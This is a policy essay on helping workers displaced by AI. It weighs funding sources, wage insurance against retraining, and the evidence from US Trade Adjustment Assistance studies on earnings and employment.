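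Better statistics may not settle the question either. *No-Regrets Bets* (Fain, 2026) reports new Stanford figures on workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations highly exposed to AI. Their employment was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with that of similarly aged workers in less exposed occupations. A year earlier, the gap was 13 percent. The researchers could not establish whether AI was the cause. Slower hiring could also produce this gap without any layoffs, and graduates who were never hired cannot file a claim for a lost job.

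According to PolicyRisk's *AI Workforce PREPARE Act*, the bill would require companies to say in mass-layoff notices when AI was a substantial factor, and to estimate the percentage of jobs lost to it. It also calls for a study to design a "Rapid AI Adjustment Assistance Program." A House discussion draft from June, *The Great American AI Act* (2026), has sections on the same two subjects. The notices would provide useful data, but they would become less reliable if money depended on them. Employers would have a reason to blame the economy if AI layoffs were taxed, or to blame AI if their workers could then get extra public benefits.

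The Century Foundation proposes instead that the Labor Department keep a list of affected occupations and check claims against it. This would be quicker, but the list could easily be wrong. The foundation's own analysis used estimates of how much of each job existing technology could automate, which were 86 percent for bookkeeping clerks and 38 percent for computer programmers. A list with a 70 percent cutoff would have left out programmers a few years before AI systems began to write code well.

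Warner's bill would not require workers to show that AI was the sole or primary cause of their job loss. Officials would use unemployment claims, wage records, hiring trends and other indicators to decide whom to help first. The priority groups include everyone receiving unemployment benefits, all dislocated workers, recent graduates who face weak hiring, and people trying to move into fields with strong demand. Defining the groups this broadly would avoid many disputes over eligibility but would do little to ration a small fund.

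Most help could also go to all displaced workers, not only those displaced by AI. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth leans toward this, partly because it sees no good reason to treat a well-paid worker displaced by AI far more generously than a low-wage worker laid off for another reason. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* makes a similar case for relying on unemployment insurance, which already exists in all 50 states.

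Anthropic (2026), which develops AI models, also avoids the question of cause in its economic policy framework by tying its recommendations to the unemployment rate. At around 5 percent, these include grants for training programs connected to employers. At around 10 percent, Anthropic would add longer unemployment benefits, subsidized retraining in the hardest-hit industries, and monthly payments to people whose benefits have run out. Because the unemployment rate leaves out people who stop looking for work, it can understate the damage, and Anthropic suggests watching labor force participation and wages as well.

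A universal program would spend money on people who would have recovered without it, including many like the quarter of displaced German workers who came out ahead. It could also be slow and prone to error. During the pandemic, many states took months to implement emergency unemployment benefits and made billions of dollars in improper payments. But according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, TAA's administrators put more effort into excluding ineligible workers than into enrolling eligible ones. Since layoffs caused by AI are even harder to identify than those caused by trade, paying some people unnecessarily seems better than repeating that mistake.

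### Making AI companies pay

Kaldor argued that the winners should pay, and taxpayers as a whole are only a rough substitute for them. Congress planned something closer to this for trade in 1974, when it created a trust fund for TAA that was supposed to grow with imports, but the government never put the plan into effect.

Warner's fund would raise money from AI infrastructure, without directly taxing the use of AI. Revenue would therefore tend to rise as the industry grew. However, the Labor Department could spend only what Congress appropriated, so money in the fund would not guarantee benefits for workers.

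In The American Prospect, Representative Greg Casar proposes a tax on AI companies to create jobs as fast as AI eliminates them. He would adjust the rate as needed to meet that goal. His model is the Universal Service Fund, whose fee on telephone providers changes every quarter to cover the cost of subsidized service. Critics may object that the tax would slow the adoption of AI, which Casar considers partly an advantage. Under Kaldor's reasoning, however, slower adoption also means smaller gains to share.

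Some companies have offered money voluntarily. Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation are among the anchor partners of RAISE US. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic says it is willing to help fund the responses it recommends, and commits $350 million. Of this, $200 million is for research and policy trials, and $150 million is for a fellowship program for people early in their careers. Neither commitment is a general fund for retraining displaced workers, and companies can stop giving whenever they choose.

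More money for courses would not solve a general shortage of jobs. Casar compares funding only training during mass unemployment to offering "swimming lessons to passengers of the Titanic." Anthropic also accepts that retraining might not restore full employment if AI can replace human labor across most of the economy. It expects unprecedented unemployment would require new taxes and long-term income replacement for a large share of workers. A public program that offers both grants and income support could shift its money from courses to living costs as vacancies disappear. Money lent for tuition can't be redirected this way because the school has already spent it.

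## The case for insuring wages instead of paying for courses

Loans and grants both pay for courses, and a course is worth its price only if it leads to a better job. Supporters of wage insurance would instead pay displaced workers directly once they take a new job at lower pay. They start from evidence that lower wages account for most of these workers' long-term loss. Parsons (2023), in *How should job displacement wage losses be insured?*, adds that this holds even for long-tenure workers who move from one full-time job to another.

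The Hamilton Project (2023), a policy group at the Brookings Institution, estimates that a typical displaced long-tenure worker loses about $220,000 by retirement. The loss is smaller for people who find similar work and much larger for those who have to enter a new industry or occupation. Retraining usually prepares people for a new occupation, so the workers who take it usually have a larger loss to make up.

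Courses also delay the next job, which is known as the lock-in effect. A worker who could start a job at $40,000 a year but takes a six-month course first gives up $20,000 in wages, less any benefits drawn in the meantime.

Finally, retraining requires foresight about which industries and places will grow, as Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024) point out in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*. Wage insurance doesn't require that forecast, because the worker takes a job that already exists.

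### How wage insurance works

Suppose a 52-year-old factory clerk earning $50,000 a year loses the job to imports and draws unemployment benefits. Three months later, the clerk finds a job at $40,000. The unemployment benefits stop, and TAA's wage insurance pays half of the $10,000 gap, or $5,000 a year, for two years.

The amount depends on the job the clerk accepts. TAA capped total payments at $10,000 and excluded workers who earned more than $50,000 in the new job.

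| New job pays | Yearly payment | Income in the first year | Total over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 | $0 |
| $46,000 | $2,000 | $48,000 | $4,000 |
| $40,000 | $5,000 | $45,000 | $10,000 |
| $30,000 | $10,000 | $40,000 | $10,000, all in the first year |

A worker whose wage falls from *w₀* to *w* receives *w* + ½(*w₀* − *w*) while the payments last, so each dollar of lost pay costs the worker only 50 cents. In the standard economic model of job search, this leads workers to lower their reservation wage, which is the lowest pay they will accept, and to search harder because any offer is now worth more to them. Both effects get workers in the model back to work sooner.

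TAA's rules also gave workers a reason to find a job quickly. The two-year period began when the worker found a job or ran out of unemployment benefits, whichever came first. If the clerk had taken a year to find the $40,000 job, and unemployment benefits had lasted six months, only 18 months of payments would have remained. The delay would have cost the clerk $2,500 in wage insurance as well as the missed pay.

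Severance pay is the most common protection against wage losses, according to Parsons. It has no such effect, because the worker gets a fixed sum. Governments have also tried reemployment bonuses, which reward people for finding work quickly but are the same size whatever the new job pays.

Workers cannot buy meaningful wage insurance privately. Hyman and colleagues suggest two reasons. Workers cannot easily pledge their future earnings as collateral, which is Friedman's problem again, and they know more than insurers about their own risk. If an insurer offered everyone the same policy, people whose employers were about to automate their jobs would be most eager to buy it. The insurer would have to raise the price, which would drive away people with safer jobs.

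### What happened at age 50

TAA's minimum age for wage insurance created a natural experiment. Someone laid off at 51 is much like someone laid off from the same plant at 49, but only the older worker could claim the benefit immediately. Hyman and colleagues matched TAA petitions to Census Bureau records on 76,500 workers at about 1,000 firms. Using quarterly earnings from 2007 to 2014 for 24 states and the District of Columbia, they looked for a jump in outcomes at the age cutoff.

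Disability insurance, like wage insurance, becomes easier to get at 50, which draws some people out of work and could hide a benefit from wage insurance. The researchers therefore made the same comparison among workers whose TAA petitions the Department of Labor had denied. These workers faced the same disability rules but could not get wage insurance. Subtracting their change at 50 from the change among approved workers should leave the effect of wage insurance.

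The main results cover everyone who was eligible, including people who never drew a payment:

- **Employment** was 8 to 17 percentage points higher during the first two years after the layoff. The difference faded to zero after four years.
- **Time out of work** fell by 1.26 quarters, or almost four months, over the four years.
- **Cumulative earnings** rose by more than $18,000 over four years, not counting the payments themselves. Workers just too young to qualify earned an average of $68,630 over the same period, so this was a gain of about 26 percent.

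Most of the extra earnings came from spending less time out of work. At $40,000 a year, 1.26 more quarters of employment would bring in $12,600. Workers did not appear to accept lower wages than they otherwise would have, although wage insurance gave them an incentive to. One explanation is that job offers get worse the longer a person is unemployed, so returning to work sooner offsets the effect of being willing to accept lower pay.

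The size of the earnings gain depends heavily on the denied workers. The line for their cumulative earnings stays near zero for five quarters and then falls to about −$14,000 by the end of the fourth year, according to *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. Subtracting this negative figure makes the estimated benefit much bigger. Hyman and colleagues defend the comparison by showing that the approved and denied workers had similar characteristics. The two groups also had similar results at age 55, when disability rules change again but eligibility for wage insurance does not.

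Workers under 50 could get TAA's extended benefits only while in training, so some were out of work because they were taking courses. The study therefore measures the effect of adding wage insurance to an offer of training. The researchers' simulations suggest that the results do not depend on how generous the other benefits are, but simulations are weaker evidence than the comparison itself.

Earlier trials were less successful. Canada offered randomly chosen workers in five cities 75 percent of the gap between their old and new wages for two years, with modest effects. Germany offered workers aged 50 and over half of the gap in the first year and 30 percent in the second, but few claimed the payments, and estimates of their effect on employment varied widely. The eligibility rules may explain these results. Canadian workers had to find a full-time job within 26 weeks, and German workers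 had to apply before starting their new job. TAA's pilot also had a 26-week deadline, and few people received payments until Congress removed the deadline in 2009.

### Whether it pays for itself

Hyman and colleagues estimate that the program saved the government money overall, because lower spending on unemployment benefits and higher tax revenue together exceeded the wage insurance payments.

A rough calculation shows how extra tax revenue could cover the payments. The average recipient claimed about $5,600 in total, but most eligible workers claimed nothing. In a sample from Virginia, 30 percent of workers aged 50 to 54 drew the benefit, which would mean an average cost of $1,680 per eligible worker. If each eligible worker earned an extra $18,000, as estimated, and paid 20 percent of it in tax, the government would collect $3,600. The extra tax alone would cover the payments as long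 as the true gain were at least $8,400, less than half the estimate.

This result may not hold for a much larger program. Fewer than 0.3 percent of people filing new unemployment claims were eligible for TAA's wage insurance, and employers did not know which applicants were eligible. If most displaced workers had wage insurance, employers could offer lower wages and expect the government to make up part of the difference. Insured workers might also take jobs that other people would have gotten, in which case some of the extra tax they paid would replace tax those people would have paid.

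### Younger and white-collar workers

A comparison at age 50 is weak evidence about 30-year-olds. Older workers have fewer years to benefit from a new skill, and research on employment programs finds lower returns for them. Younger workers have more to lose by quickly accepting a dead-end job. Supporters had hoped wage insurance would help people move into growing industries and learn on the job, but Hyman and colleagues found no effect on whether workers changed industries. They suggest this may be because workers at 50 are already late in their careers.

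The evidence is also thin for the office workers whom AI may displace. The program covered some service workers, and its effects did not differ by education, which is encouraging, but the income limit excluded most well-paid professionals. A programmer whose pay fell from $130,000 a year to $90,000 would have received nothing from TAA. Without the income limit, TAA would have paid half the gap, or $20,000 a year, and the programmer would have reached the $10,000 cap in six months. It is unknown whether a payment that small compared with the loss would change how the programmer looks for work.

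### Litan's transition insurance

The economist Robert Litan has supported wage insurance since the 1980s, when he and Robert Lawrence proposed it as a way to protect free trade. In *Wage insurance* (2016), Litan presented it as a policy that could appeal to both parties. A summary from Brookings (2016), where Litan is a fellow, describes a payment to laid-off workers who take lower-paying jobs. The amount would depend on how much income they had lost, and it would supplement unemployment insurance. Hyman and colleagues list his earlier proposals among those with a subsidy rate, duration and cap similar to TAA's.

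Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* (October 2026) adapts the idea to job losses from AI, adding details and cost estimates. Whether such a plan is affordable depends mainly on how much it pays each worker. Giving 550,000 displaced workers TAA's average wage insurance payment of $5,600 would cost about $3.1 billion, compared with nearly $14 billion a year for training the same number.

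But that average reflects TAA's low limits. If a program without those limits paid an average of $20,000 over two years, it would cost $11 billion, not much less than training. A program that replaces a large part of a professional's lost pay therefore won't be cheap, unless workers return to work soon enough for the extra tax they pay to cover the difference.

The funding source for wage insurance also affects incentives. A payroll tax would make all workers more expensive to employ, including those in new jobs that might replace the lost ones. General tax revenue would avoid this, but wage insurance would have to compete with other spending for it. Congress could also tax AI companies, but it would have to decide what to tax, as it would to fund grants.

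Others want to start with trials. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, recommends designing and piloting wage insurance because forecasts of AI's effect on jobs differ so widely. Raimondo, the co-founder of RAISE US, also suggests that states test wage support for people who take lower-paid work. She said in the Masters of Scale interview *A bipartisan fight for workers in the age of AI* that governors would expect outside money to pay for much of it. Pilots that included younger and higher-paid workers would fill the largest gaps in the TAA evidence, but they would be too small to show how employers respond when most applicants have wage insurance.

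### Doubts about retraining on a large scale

Some critics doubt that retraining can cope with rapid, widespread displacement, whoever pays for it, partly because of its poor record. Molly Kinder, a senior fellow at Brookings, calls retraining "one of the worst-performing categories of labor market intervention" in a Miami Herald column. In *AI & the Retraining Challenge*, Jacobs, who works on AI policy at the AI developer Google DeepMind, is also unimpressed by past American programs.

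The limited number of vacancies is a stronger argument against paying for courses than retraining's poor record, which better courses might improve. Suppose 500 people in a city lose office jobs and local hospitals have 200 vacancies for medical assistants. If all 500 train as medical assistants, at least 300 will not find work in that occupation there. Replacing their loans with grants would spare them the debt but would not create more vacancies. The extra applicants could also hold down wages for the 200 who are hired.

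Training also takes time. Colleges may need months to hire teachers and design a course, and AI could reduce demand for the skill it teaches before the first class graduates.

In its June 2026 policy framework, Anthropic concedes that retraining might not restore full employment. The company would support rules and incentives to slow displacement if it outran the economy's ability to adapt. Anthropic has a financial interest because it sells AI models and would benefit if public programs made their adoption easier to accept. Its support for such rules is more notable because slower adoption would reduce its sales. But it wants the rules to apply to every company, which would keep competitors from gaining an advantage.

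In *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition*, Phil Gramm, a former Republican senator, and Michael Solon of the Hudson Institute reject both training programs and income supplements. They argue that such safety nets have failed before and could leave millions of people idle. The objection about idleness is weaker against wage insurance than against most benefits, because people receive it only if they work. In the TAA study, wage insurance increased employment.

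### If there is no next job

Wage insurance pays nothing to people who cannot find work. It would have excluded the one-third of recently displaced workers who were unemployed or out of the labor force in January 2026, and their share would rise in a severe downturn.

Hyman and colleagues found that the benefit worked about as well in areas with high unemployment as elsewhere. That suggests it can help in a weak local economy, where some employers are still hiring. The finding does not show what would happen if demand for labor fell nationwide.

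Anthropic lists wage insurance among its measures for unemployment of around 5 percent. It warns that if demand for human labor fell permanently, some of these early measures could do harm by tying income more closely to employment. Wage insurance does tie income to employment, since a person has to find a job to receive any money.

### If the worker needs a new skill

The other main objection is that wage insurance doesn't teach workers new skills. The payments stop after two years, while the loss can last until retirement. TAA's maximum of $10,000 would have covered less than 5 percent of the $220,000 lifetime loss. Third Way, a think tank, puts training first in its AI plan because it considers skills the strongest defense against new technology.

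Evidence from Virginia partly supports this objection. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021) followed 2,030 displaced workers, nearly 70 percent of whom had no education beyond high school. Those aged 50 to 54 could choose wage insurance, while most of those aged 45 to 49 took TAA training. The older group was more likely to be working during the first three years. After that, its employment was the same or slightly lower, and its earnings relative to earlier pay fell below the younger group's. The researchers concluded that wage insurance did not seem to lead to better-paid jobs.

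They nevertheless considered the long-term paths similar enough to compare the programs on cost. TAA as a whole spent $9.2 billion on 341,311 workers between 2009 and 2022, or about $27,000 each, compared with $5,600 for the average recipient of wage insurance. For a worker of 52, a small advantage in later earnings may not justify the extra cost. A worker of 30 would have decades longer to benefit, so a course could be the better investment if it raised pay permanently.

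## What retraining did for workers displaced by trade

Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) paid for courses for decades, so its record is the best evidence on whether retraining raises displaced workers' pay, and for how long. The two most detailed studies have conflicting results. One compared participants with similar unemployed workers and found that participants still earned less four years after losing their jobs. The other compared workers whose plants were approved for TAA with workers whose plants were denied, a decision that depended partly on luck, and found that approval raised pay by a total of about $50,000 over ten years.

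### The early evaluations

Studies from the early 1980s show little about retraining, because TAA was then mainly a source of cash. Many recipients had not lost their jobs for good. They were more likely than other displaced workers to return to their old employer and less likely to change industries.

In 1988, Congress began requiring workers to enroll in training if they wanted TAA's income support. Paul Decker and Walter Corson compared participants from February to July 1988, before the change, with those from the same months of 1989. Park (2011) summarizes their results in *Does Occupational Training by the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program Really Help Reemployment?* Three years after first claiming unemployment benefits, trainees in the earlier group earned $206 less per quarter than participants who had not trained, while trainees in the later group earned $353 more.

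Neither figure is strong evidence. *Skill Overshooting in Job Training with the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program* (Barnette and Park, 2020) reports that Decker and Corson found no significant effect of training on earnings. Participants' new jobs paid 76 percent of their old wages.

Marcal (2001) reanalyzed the same data and found that, after three years, trainees were 12 percentage points more likely to have a job than other TAA participants but earned 7 percent less. Compared with people outside the program who had used up their unemployment benefits, trainees were 9 points more likely to be working and earned 12 percent less. Reynolds and Palatucci (2012) found a similar pattern in later state records on TAA participants, according to Barnette and Park.

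These comparisons may understate the benefits of training, because a laid-off worker with no job offers is more likely to enroll in a course than one with a good offer. Trainees could then earn less than non-trainees even if every course were useful.

Critics of TAA took the results at face value. In *Trade Adjustment Assistance*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Muhlhausen describes a consensus among three earlier evaluations that the program did not improve participants' employment outcomes. That fits the findings on earnings better than those on employment, since Marcal found higher employment among trainees.

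### The government's evaluation

The Department of Labor paid two research firms, Mathematica and Social Policy Research Associates, to carry out a much larger evaluation. *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues, 2012) reports the main results. The researchers compared participants with similar people outside the program. They could not assign workers to TAA at random, because anyone who qualified had a right to its benefits.

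The researchers compared TAA participants in 26 randomly chosen states, most of whom had lost their jobs in 2005 or 2006, with people from the same local areas who had also lost manufacturing jobs and claimed unemployment insurance, but whose employers had no TAA approval. They used age, sex, race, past earnings and the local economy to estimate how likely each person was to be a TAA participant, then paired participants with comparison workers who had nearly the same estimated probability. After interviewing both groups, they adjusted the match using details such as union membership, health and years in the old job. The final survey reached 2,054 participants and 1,796 comparison workers, on average 51 months after they had claimed benefits.

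TAA led more people to train. About 66 percent of participants took some education or training, compared with 27 percent of the comparison group. Participants spent an average of 49 weeks on it, compared with six weeks for the comparison group, and 51 percent earned a certificate or degree, compared with 21 percent.

The earnings results were much worse. The averages below are in 2006 dollars and include people who earned nothing.

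| Year after job loss | Participants' earnings | Comparison workers' earnings | Participants' weeks of work | Comparison workers' weeks of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $3,053 | $15,728 | 6 | 26 |
| Second | $9,574 | $22,561 | 19 | 38 |
| Third | $13,548 | $20,999 | 28 | 37 |
| Fourth | $15,917 | $19,189 | 33 | 35 |

Over the four years, participants earned about $37,000 less than the comparison group. Most of the loss came in the first two years, when some gap was inevitable because many participants were in class. The fourth-year gap is more troubling because participants worked nearly as many weeks as the comparison group but earned 17 percent less, mainly because of lower pay.

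The earnings gap between participants and the comparison group narrowed by about $9,700 from the second year to the fourth. Roughly two-thirds of that came from a rise in participants' earnings. The rest came from a fall in the comparison group's earnings, which coincided with the recession that began in December 2007.

Results also varied by age. Among workers under 30, the earnings gap between participants and their comparison group was no longer statistically significant by the middle of the third year, though this result rests on 99 participants in the final year. Participants aged 60 and over still earned $1,347 less per quarter at the end, partly because more of them had retired. But the largest gap in the last quarter was among participants in their thirties, who earned $1,369 less than their comparison group although they were about as likely to be working.

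Those who trained did better than those who only drew income support. In the last quarter, workers with TAA-funded training were as likely to have a job as their comparison group and earned $569 (11 percent) less. Participants who took income support without training were 9 percentage points less likely to be working and earned $1,274 less. Schochet and colleagues call these results only suggestive because the two groups differed from the start. For example, some people had waivers from the training requirement because they were in poor health or about to retire.

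### The dispute over the comparison group

About 83 percent of TAA participants used up their regular unemployment benefits, compared with 45 percent of the comparison group. How to interpret the results depends on what caused this difference.

If a machinist turns down a job to take a TAA course and runs out of unemployment benefits while studying, TAA caused that long spell without work, and an evaluation should count it against the program. A machinist who turns to TAA as a last resort, after applying for jobs for six months and getting no offers, was harder to employ from the start. Comparing that person with someone who found work in a month would be misleading.

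To allow for the second possibility, the evaluators also compared participants only with people who had used up their unemployment benefits. Participants were more likely than this group to be working in the last quarter, and earned about the same. D'Amico and Schochet (2012) report in *The Evaluation of the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program* that workers with TAA-funded training were 11.3 percentage points more likely to be working. They treat the two sets of results as lower and upper bounds on the program's true effect, and even the upper bound shows no gain in earnings after four years.

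The evaluators also tested their matching on people who qualified for TAA but did not use its main benefits. Many of them had probably skipped the program because they found jobs quickly. If the matching had missed important differences in employability, these people should have done better than their own comparison group, but over two years they did not.

### Costs and benefits

D'Amico and Schochet estimated that the program cost society a net $53,802 per participant, in 2006 dollars. Participants bore about half of that, $26,837, even after counting their extra benefits and lower taxes. The rest of society bore $26,965, just over half of which was program costs.

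The calculation covers only four years, and training could pay off later. To break even, participants would have to earn at least $2,124 a year more than the full comparison group from the fifth year until retirement. They earned about $3,300 less than that group in the fourth year, so their annual earnings would have to improve by roughly $5,400 relative to it. They would need to earn only $757 a year more than people who had used up their unemployment benefits to break even against them.

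The U.S. Department of Labor's *The Benefits and Costs of the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (2013) attributes the losses to the long time participants spent out of work and their lower hourly wages afterward. It adds that the benefits could exceed the costs if TAA made free-trade laws even modestly easier to pass. That is a reason for taxpayers to fund such a program, but a trainee cannot repay a loan out of the country's gains from trade.

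### Whether trainees found work in their new field

One reason for the weak results is that most trainees did not find work in the occupation they had trained for. In state records on people who left TAA between 2004 and 2007, Park found that 37.5 percent of those who took occupational courses had found a job in the occupation they studied. Schochet and colleagues found a similar share in their survey, 37 percent of those working in the fourth year. The rate was above half for health care practitioners, production workers and transportation workers, but only about a third for office staff, health care assistants and repair workers.

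Park cites a case that Katherine Boo reported in The New Yorker in 2004. A woman laid off from a Fruit of the Loom plant in Harlingen, Texas, trained as a medical assistant. She applied for 29 positions, got three interviews, and ended up serving lunch at a construction site. The state had predicted 25 openings for medical assistants in the county in 2003, but a single class had trained 85 former textile workers for the job.

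Some mismatches may occur because a trainee gets a better offer in another field. Park tested this by comparing match rates across education levels. The most educated trainees have more options, so they should have had lower match rates if trainees often left their new field for something better. Instead, match rates generally rose with education, which suggests that most people who trained for an occupation wanted to work in it.

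Trainees who found work in the occupation they trained for recovered only 2 to 3 percentage points more of their old pay than other trainees. On an old salary of $35,000, close to the average for TAA participants, that is $700 to $1,050 a year. Trainees who did not find such work recovered less than people who had not trained. Park thinks this is because people with fewer skills were more likely to enroll, which is plausible. If so, the figures do not isolate the effect of the training.

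Enrolling in a course raised the chance of finding a job by 2 percentage points, and finishing it added another 4. On-the-job training was associated with an increase of 11 to 13 points, although part of that is automatic because the employer has to hire the trainee to receive the subsidy.

The match rate is uncertain. A later study by Park puts it at 32 percent. Barnette and Park, who used records on 320,603 participants from 1998 to 2007, note that only 27 percent had a usable occupation code for the new job.

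Barnette and Park also compared trainees by the occupation they chose. Some trained for an occupation in which the average worker had at least one more year of education than they did. They earned $615 a year more than trainees who chose a less demanding field, but were 1.9 percentage points less likely to find work. Women gained the most, $1,443 a year, with no discernible loss in employment. Men gained only $173 a year and were 3.1 percentage points less likely to find a job. These results may help a trainee choose a course, but they cannot show whether training is worthwhile, because everyone in the comparison trained.

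### Hyman's study

Researchers in all of these studies could adjust only for the differences they could measure between trainees and other workers. Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, avoided this problem by making use of how the Department of Labor handled TAA petitions.

The department assigned each petition to an investigator, who decided whether foreign competition had cost the workers their jobs. The answer was often unclear, and some investigators approved many more petitions than others. Whether a group of workers got TAA could therefore depend on which investigator was free when their petition arrived.

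Suppose two investigators each handle petitions covering 1,000 workers from similar plants. The lenient one approves 700 of the workers and the strict one approves 400. Over the next ten years, the lenient investigator's workers earn an average of $235,000, and the strict investigator's earn $220,000. Both averages include the workers who were denied. If the groups were alike at the start, the extra $15,000 per worker, or $15 million in total, must come from the 300 additional approvals, so the effect is $50,000 for each additional worker approved. Researchers get the same answer by dividing $15,000 by 0.3, the difference in approval rates.

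The method works only if lenient and strict investigators received similar cases. The department told Hyman that it assigned petitions mainly by workload but also considered an investigator's experience with a company or industry. He therefore compared workers within narrowly defined industries and adjusted for each investigator's specialization. After these adjustments, an investigator's leniency was almost unrelated to the workers' earlier earnings, age or education. The estimates also show no difference in earnings before the layoffs, when TAA could not have affected them.

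Hyman linked the petitions to Census Bureau employment records from 24 states and the District of Columbia for 1990 to 2011. He identified about 300,000 displaced workers. His preferred estimates use 177,000 of them with a steady work history, who had earned an average of about $27,000 a year.

The method changes the answer. In a conventional comparison, workers with TAA approval earned $964 a year less than workers without it in the years after training. With the investigators' leniency taken into account, Hyman found a large gain:

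- **Cumulative earnings** were about $50,000 higher after ten years, even though workers gave up roughly $10,000 while training.
- **Employment** rose by 0.64 quarters a year, or about eight weeks. Hyman estimates that this accounts for two-thirds of the gain.
- **Higher wages** account for the other third, or about $16,500 over the ten years.

A 2022 version of *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, which the Census Bureau released, has the same headline results.

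The split of the earnings gain between employment and wages is rough. Hyman multiplied the extra quarters of work by average quarterly pay, which comes to about $34,000, and divided that by the cumulative gain of $50,000. But his year-by-year estimates average $10,256 for the second year through the tenth, or about $92,000 in total, and extra employment would explain only 37 percent of that. The $50,000 figure is probably lower because it counts years missing from a worker's records as zero.

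There is another reason to be cautious about the size of the effect. The $50,000 is an average for everyone whose petition succeeded, because Hyman could not see who had used the benefits. Schochet and colleagues found that about half of eligible workers used them. If only those workers gained, their average gain was about $100,000, or nearly four years of pay at the old job. Hyman concludes that his estimate understates the effect on participants. But a gain that large would be remarkable for mostly vocational courses, so the $50,000 estimate may instead be too high.

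### How the gain faded

The gain was largest in the years just after training. It then shrank, and by the tenth year workers with TAA approval earned no more than similar workers without it.

Hyman attributes the fading of the gain to courses that taught skills employers wanted at the time but that later became obsolete. About 62 percent of participants took occupational courses, usually shorter than a college degree, and approval had no detectable effect on formal education. In states where TAA trainees typically spent longer in training, the gain did not fade.

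This explanation would be worrying for anyone retraining because of AI, but the evidence for it is indirect. The gap would also have closed if workers without TAA had gradually found better jobs on their own. And states with longer courses may differ in other ways, such as having better community colleges.

Workers from counties with above-average unemployment gained almost twice as much as others. In those counties, approval made people about 20 percentage points more likely to leave the local labor market and 28 points more likely to change industry. People who moved away account for most of the overall gain, though they may have been more employable to begin with. For someone in a town that has lost its main factory, a new skill may be valuable mostly because employers in other towns want it.

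### Training or income support

Once approved, the typical recipient got about $7,500 a year for training and $15,000 a year in extended unemployment benefits, according to Hyman. The $50,000 is the effect of being offered both, so some of it could come from the income support, which may have given workers time to find a better job or money to move.

Hyman believes that training mattered more than income support. Workers found jobs soon after their courses, which suggests that the benefits had not simply paid for a longer job search. The lasting gains in states with longer training also seem to support this view, but people in longer courses could also draw income support for longer.

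The government's evaluation also cannot show whether the training itself helped. Trainees did better than people who only drew income support, but some of those people were ill or close to retirement. No study of TAA has tested training without income support, which is what a tuition-only loan would fund.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ in how they treat workers who quickly find good jobs. Suppose two people lose their jobs in March, one at a plant with TAA approval and one at a plant without it, and both find good jobs in May. The first never uses TAA's benefits, so Schochet and colleagues leave them out of the participant group. The second can still end up in the comparison group and raise its average. Hyman avoids this problem by including everyone from both kinds of plant, whether or not they used the program.

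This probably makes the government's results too pessimistic, but it cannot explain the whole disagreement. When the evaluators combined participants with eligible workers who had not taken part, the estimated losses fell by about half, while Hyman estimates a large gain for a similarly broad group.

The evaluation's four-year follow-up also does not fully explain why its results differ from Hyman's. Hyman found the largest gains soon after training, when participants in the evaluation were still behind. The results therefore conflict for the same stage of workers' lives, even allowing for Hyman's counting from the petition decision, which could come up to a year after the layoff. Four years is nonetheless too short to judge training that can take two years or more, and about 8 percent of participants were still in training at the end of the evaluation. A longer study might have found a better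 total.

The recession is a better explanation. About half of the evaluation's trainees finished their courses after it began, while many comparison workers had found jobs before it. The evaluators could partly test this by comparing participants who claimed unemployment benefits before 2006 with those who claimed later. In the fourth year, the earlier claimants earned much less than their comparison group, but the later claimants did not. Participants in the two periods had almost the same earnings, so the difference came almost entirely from the comparison workers, who earned less if they lost their jobs later. Hyman's records run from 1990 to 2011 and include many years in which trainees returned to a stronger economy.

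Hyman found that workers from high-unemployment counties gained the most, but Schochet and colleagues found that fourth-year losses were concentrated in areas of high unemployment. A possible reason for the difference is that workers can leave a depressed county while the rest of the country is hiring, but cannot escape a national recession by moving. Many workers in Hyman's study moved, whereas in the government's evaluation TAA had very little effect on whether people moved.

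Finally, the studies cover different workers. Hyman's estimate applies only to people whose approval depended on which investigator handled the petition. If a clothing company closes a plant and opens one in Mexico, any investigator will approve the petition, so the estimate doesn't cover its workers. Some of the workers it does cover may have lost their jobs to new technology as much as to imports, and their skills may have been easier to use elsewhere. However, Hyman found no significant difference in results between industries with low and high exposure to trade, which counts against this explanation.

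Hyman's study accounts better for who chooses to train, and its result makes it hard to argue that TAA was useless. The government's evaluation is better evidence of what happened to the average participant who retrained just before a downturn. That experience may be more relevant if AI causes layoffs in many industries at once.

### What a borrower would have faced

A worker who had borrowed to take a TAA course would have earned very little at first. In the government's evaluation, participants earned an average of about $12,600 in the first two years combined. Those who found work took an average of 86 weeks, versus 36 weeks in the comparison group.

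The risk of a bad outcome was also high. After four years, 35 percent of participants were out of work, and 21 percent had not held a job since the layoff. Job loss itself explains much of this, since the figures for the comparison group were 31 and 13 percent. But a lender would need the participants who did badly to repay their loans, whatever the cause.

The share who failed to regain their old wage must be higher than the 21 percent who never worked. Among participants who found work, the first job paid 83 percent of the old wage on average, compared with 91 percent for the comparison group. Barnette and Park found an average of about 87 percent in their larger sample, in which 77 percent of participants were working within three quarters of leaving the program. These averages don't show how much outcomes varied. Participants would recover 83 percent on average if everyone took a 17 percent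 pay cut, or if half returned to full pay and the other half lost a third of theirs. In the second case, people's ability to repay a loan would vary far more.

The timing of repayments would matter too. If Hyman is right, the extra earnings arrive early and are gone within ten years, so a long loan could outlast them. If the government's evaluation is right, participants' earnings are still behind after four years, so a short loan would fall due before the course had raised their earnings.

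Hyman calculates that training under TAA gave workers a return of 49.5 percent a year. This figure counts only the earnings they gave up as a cost, because the government paid the tuition, so the return would be lower for workers who had to borrow for it. For society as a whole, which also bears the program's costs, he estimates a return of between 0 and 9.1 percent, depending on how much the taxes that fund the program harm the economy. He also finds that the extra taxes workers paid on their higher earnings did not cover the government's spending.

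A tuition loan would not have replaced the income support from Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA). Over three years, participants received almost $20,000 in unemployment benefits and TAA payments, nearly $11,000 more than the comparison group.

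## What other retraining programs have achieved

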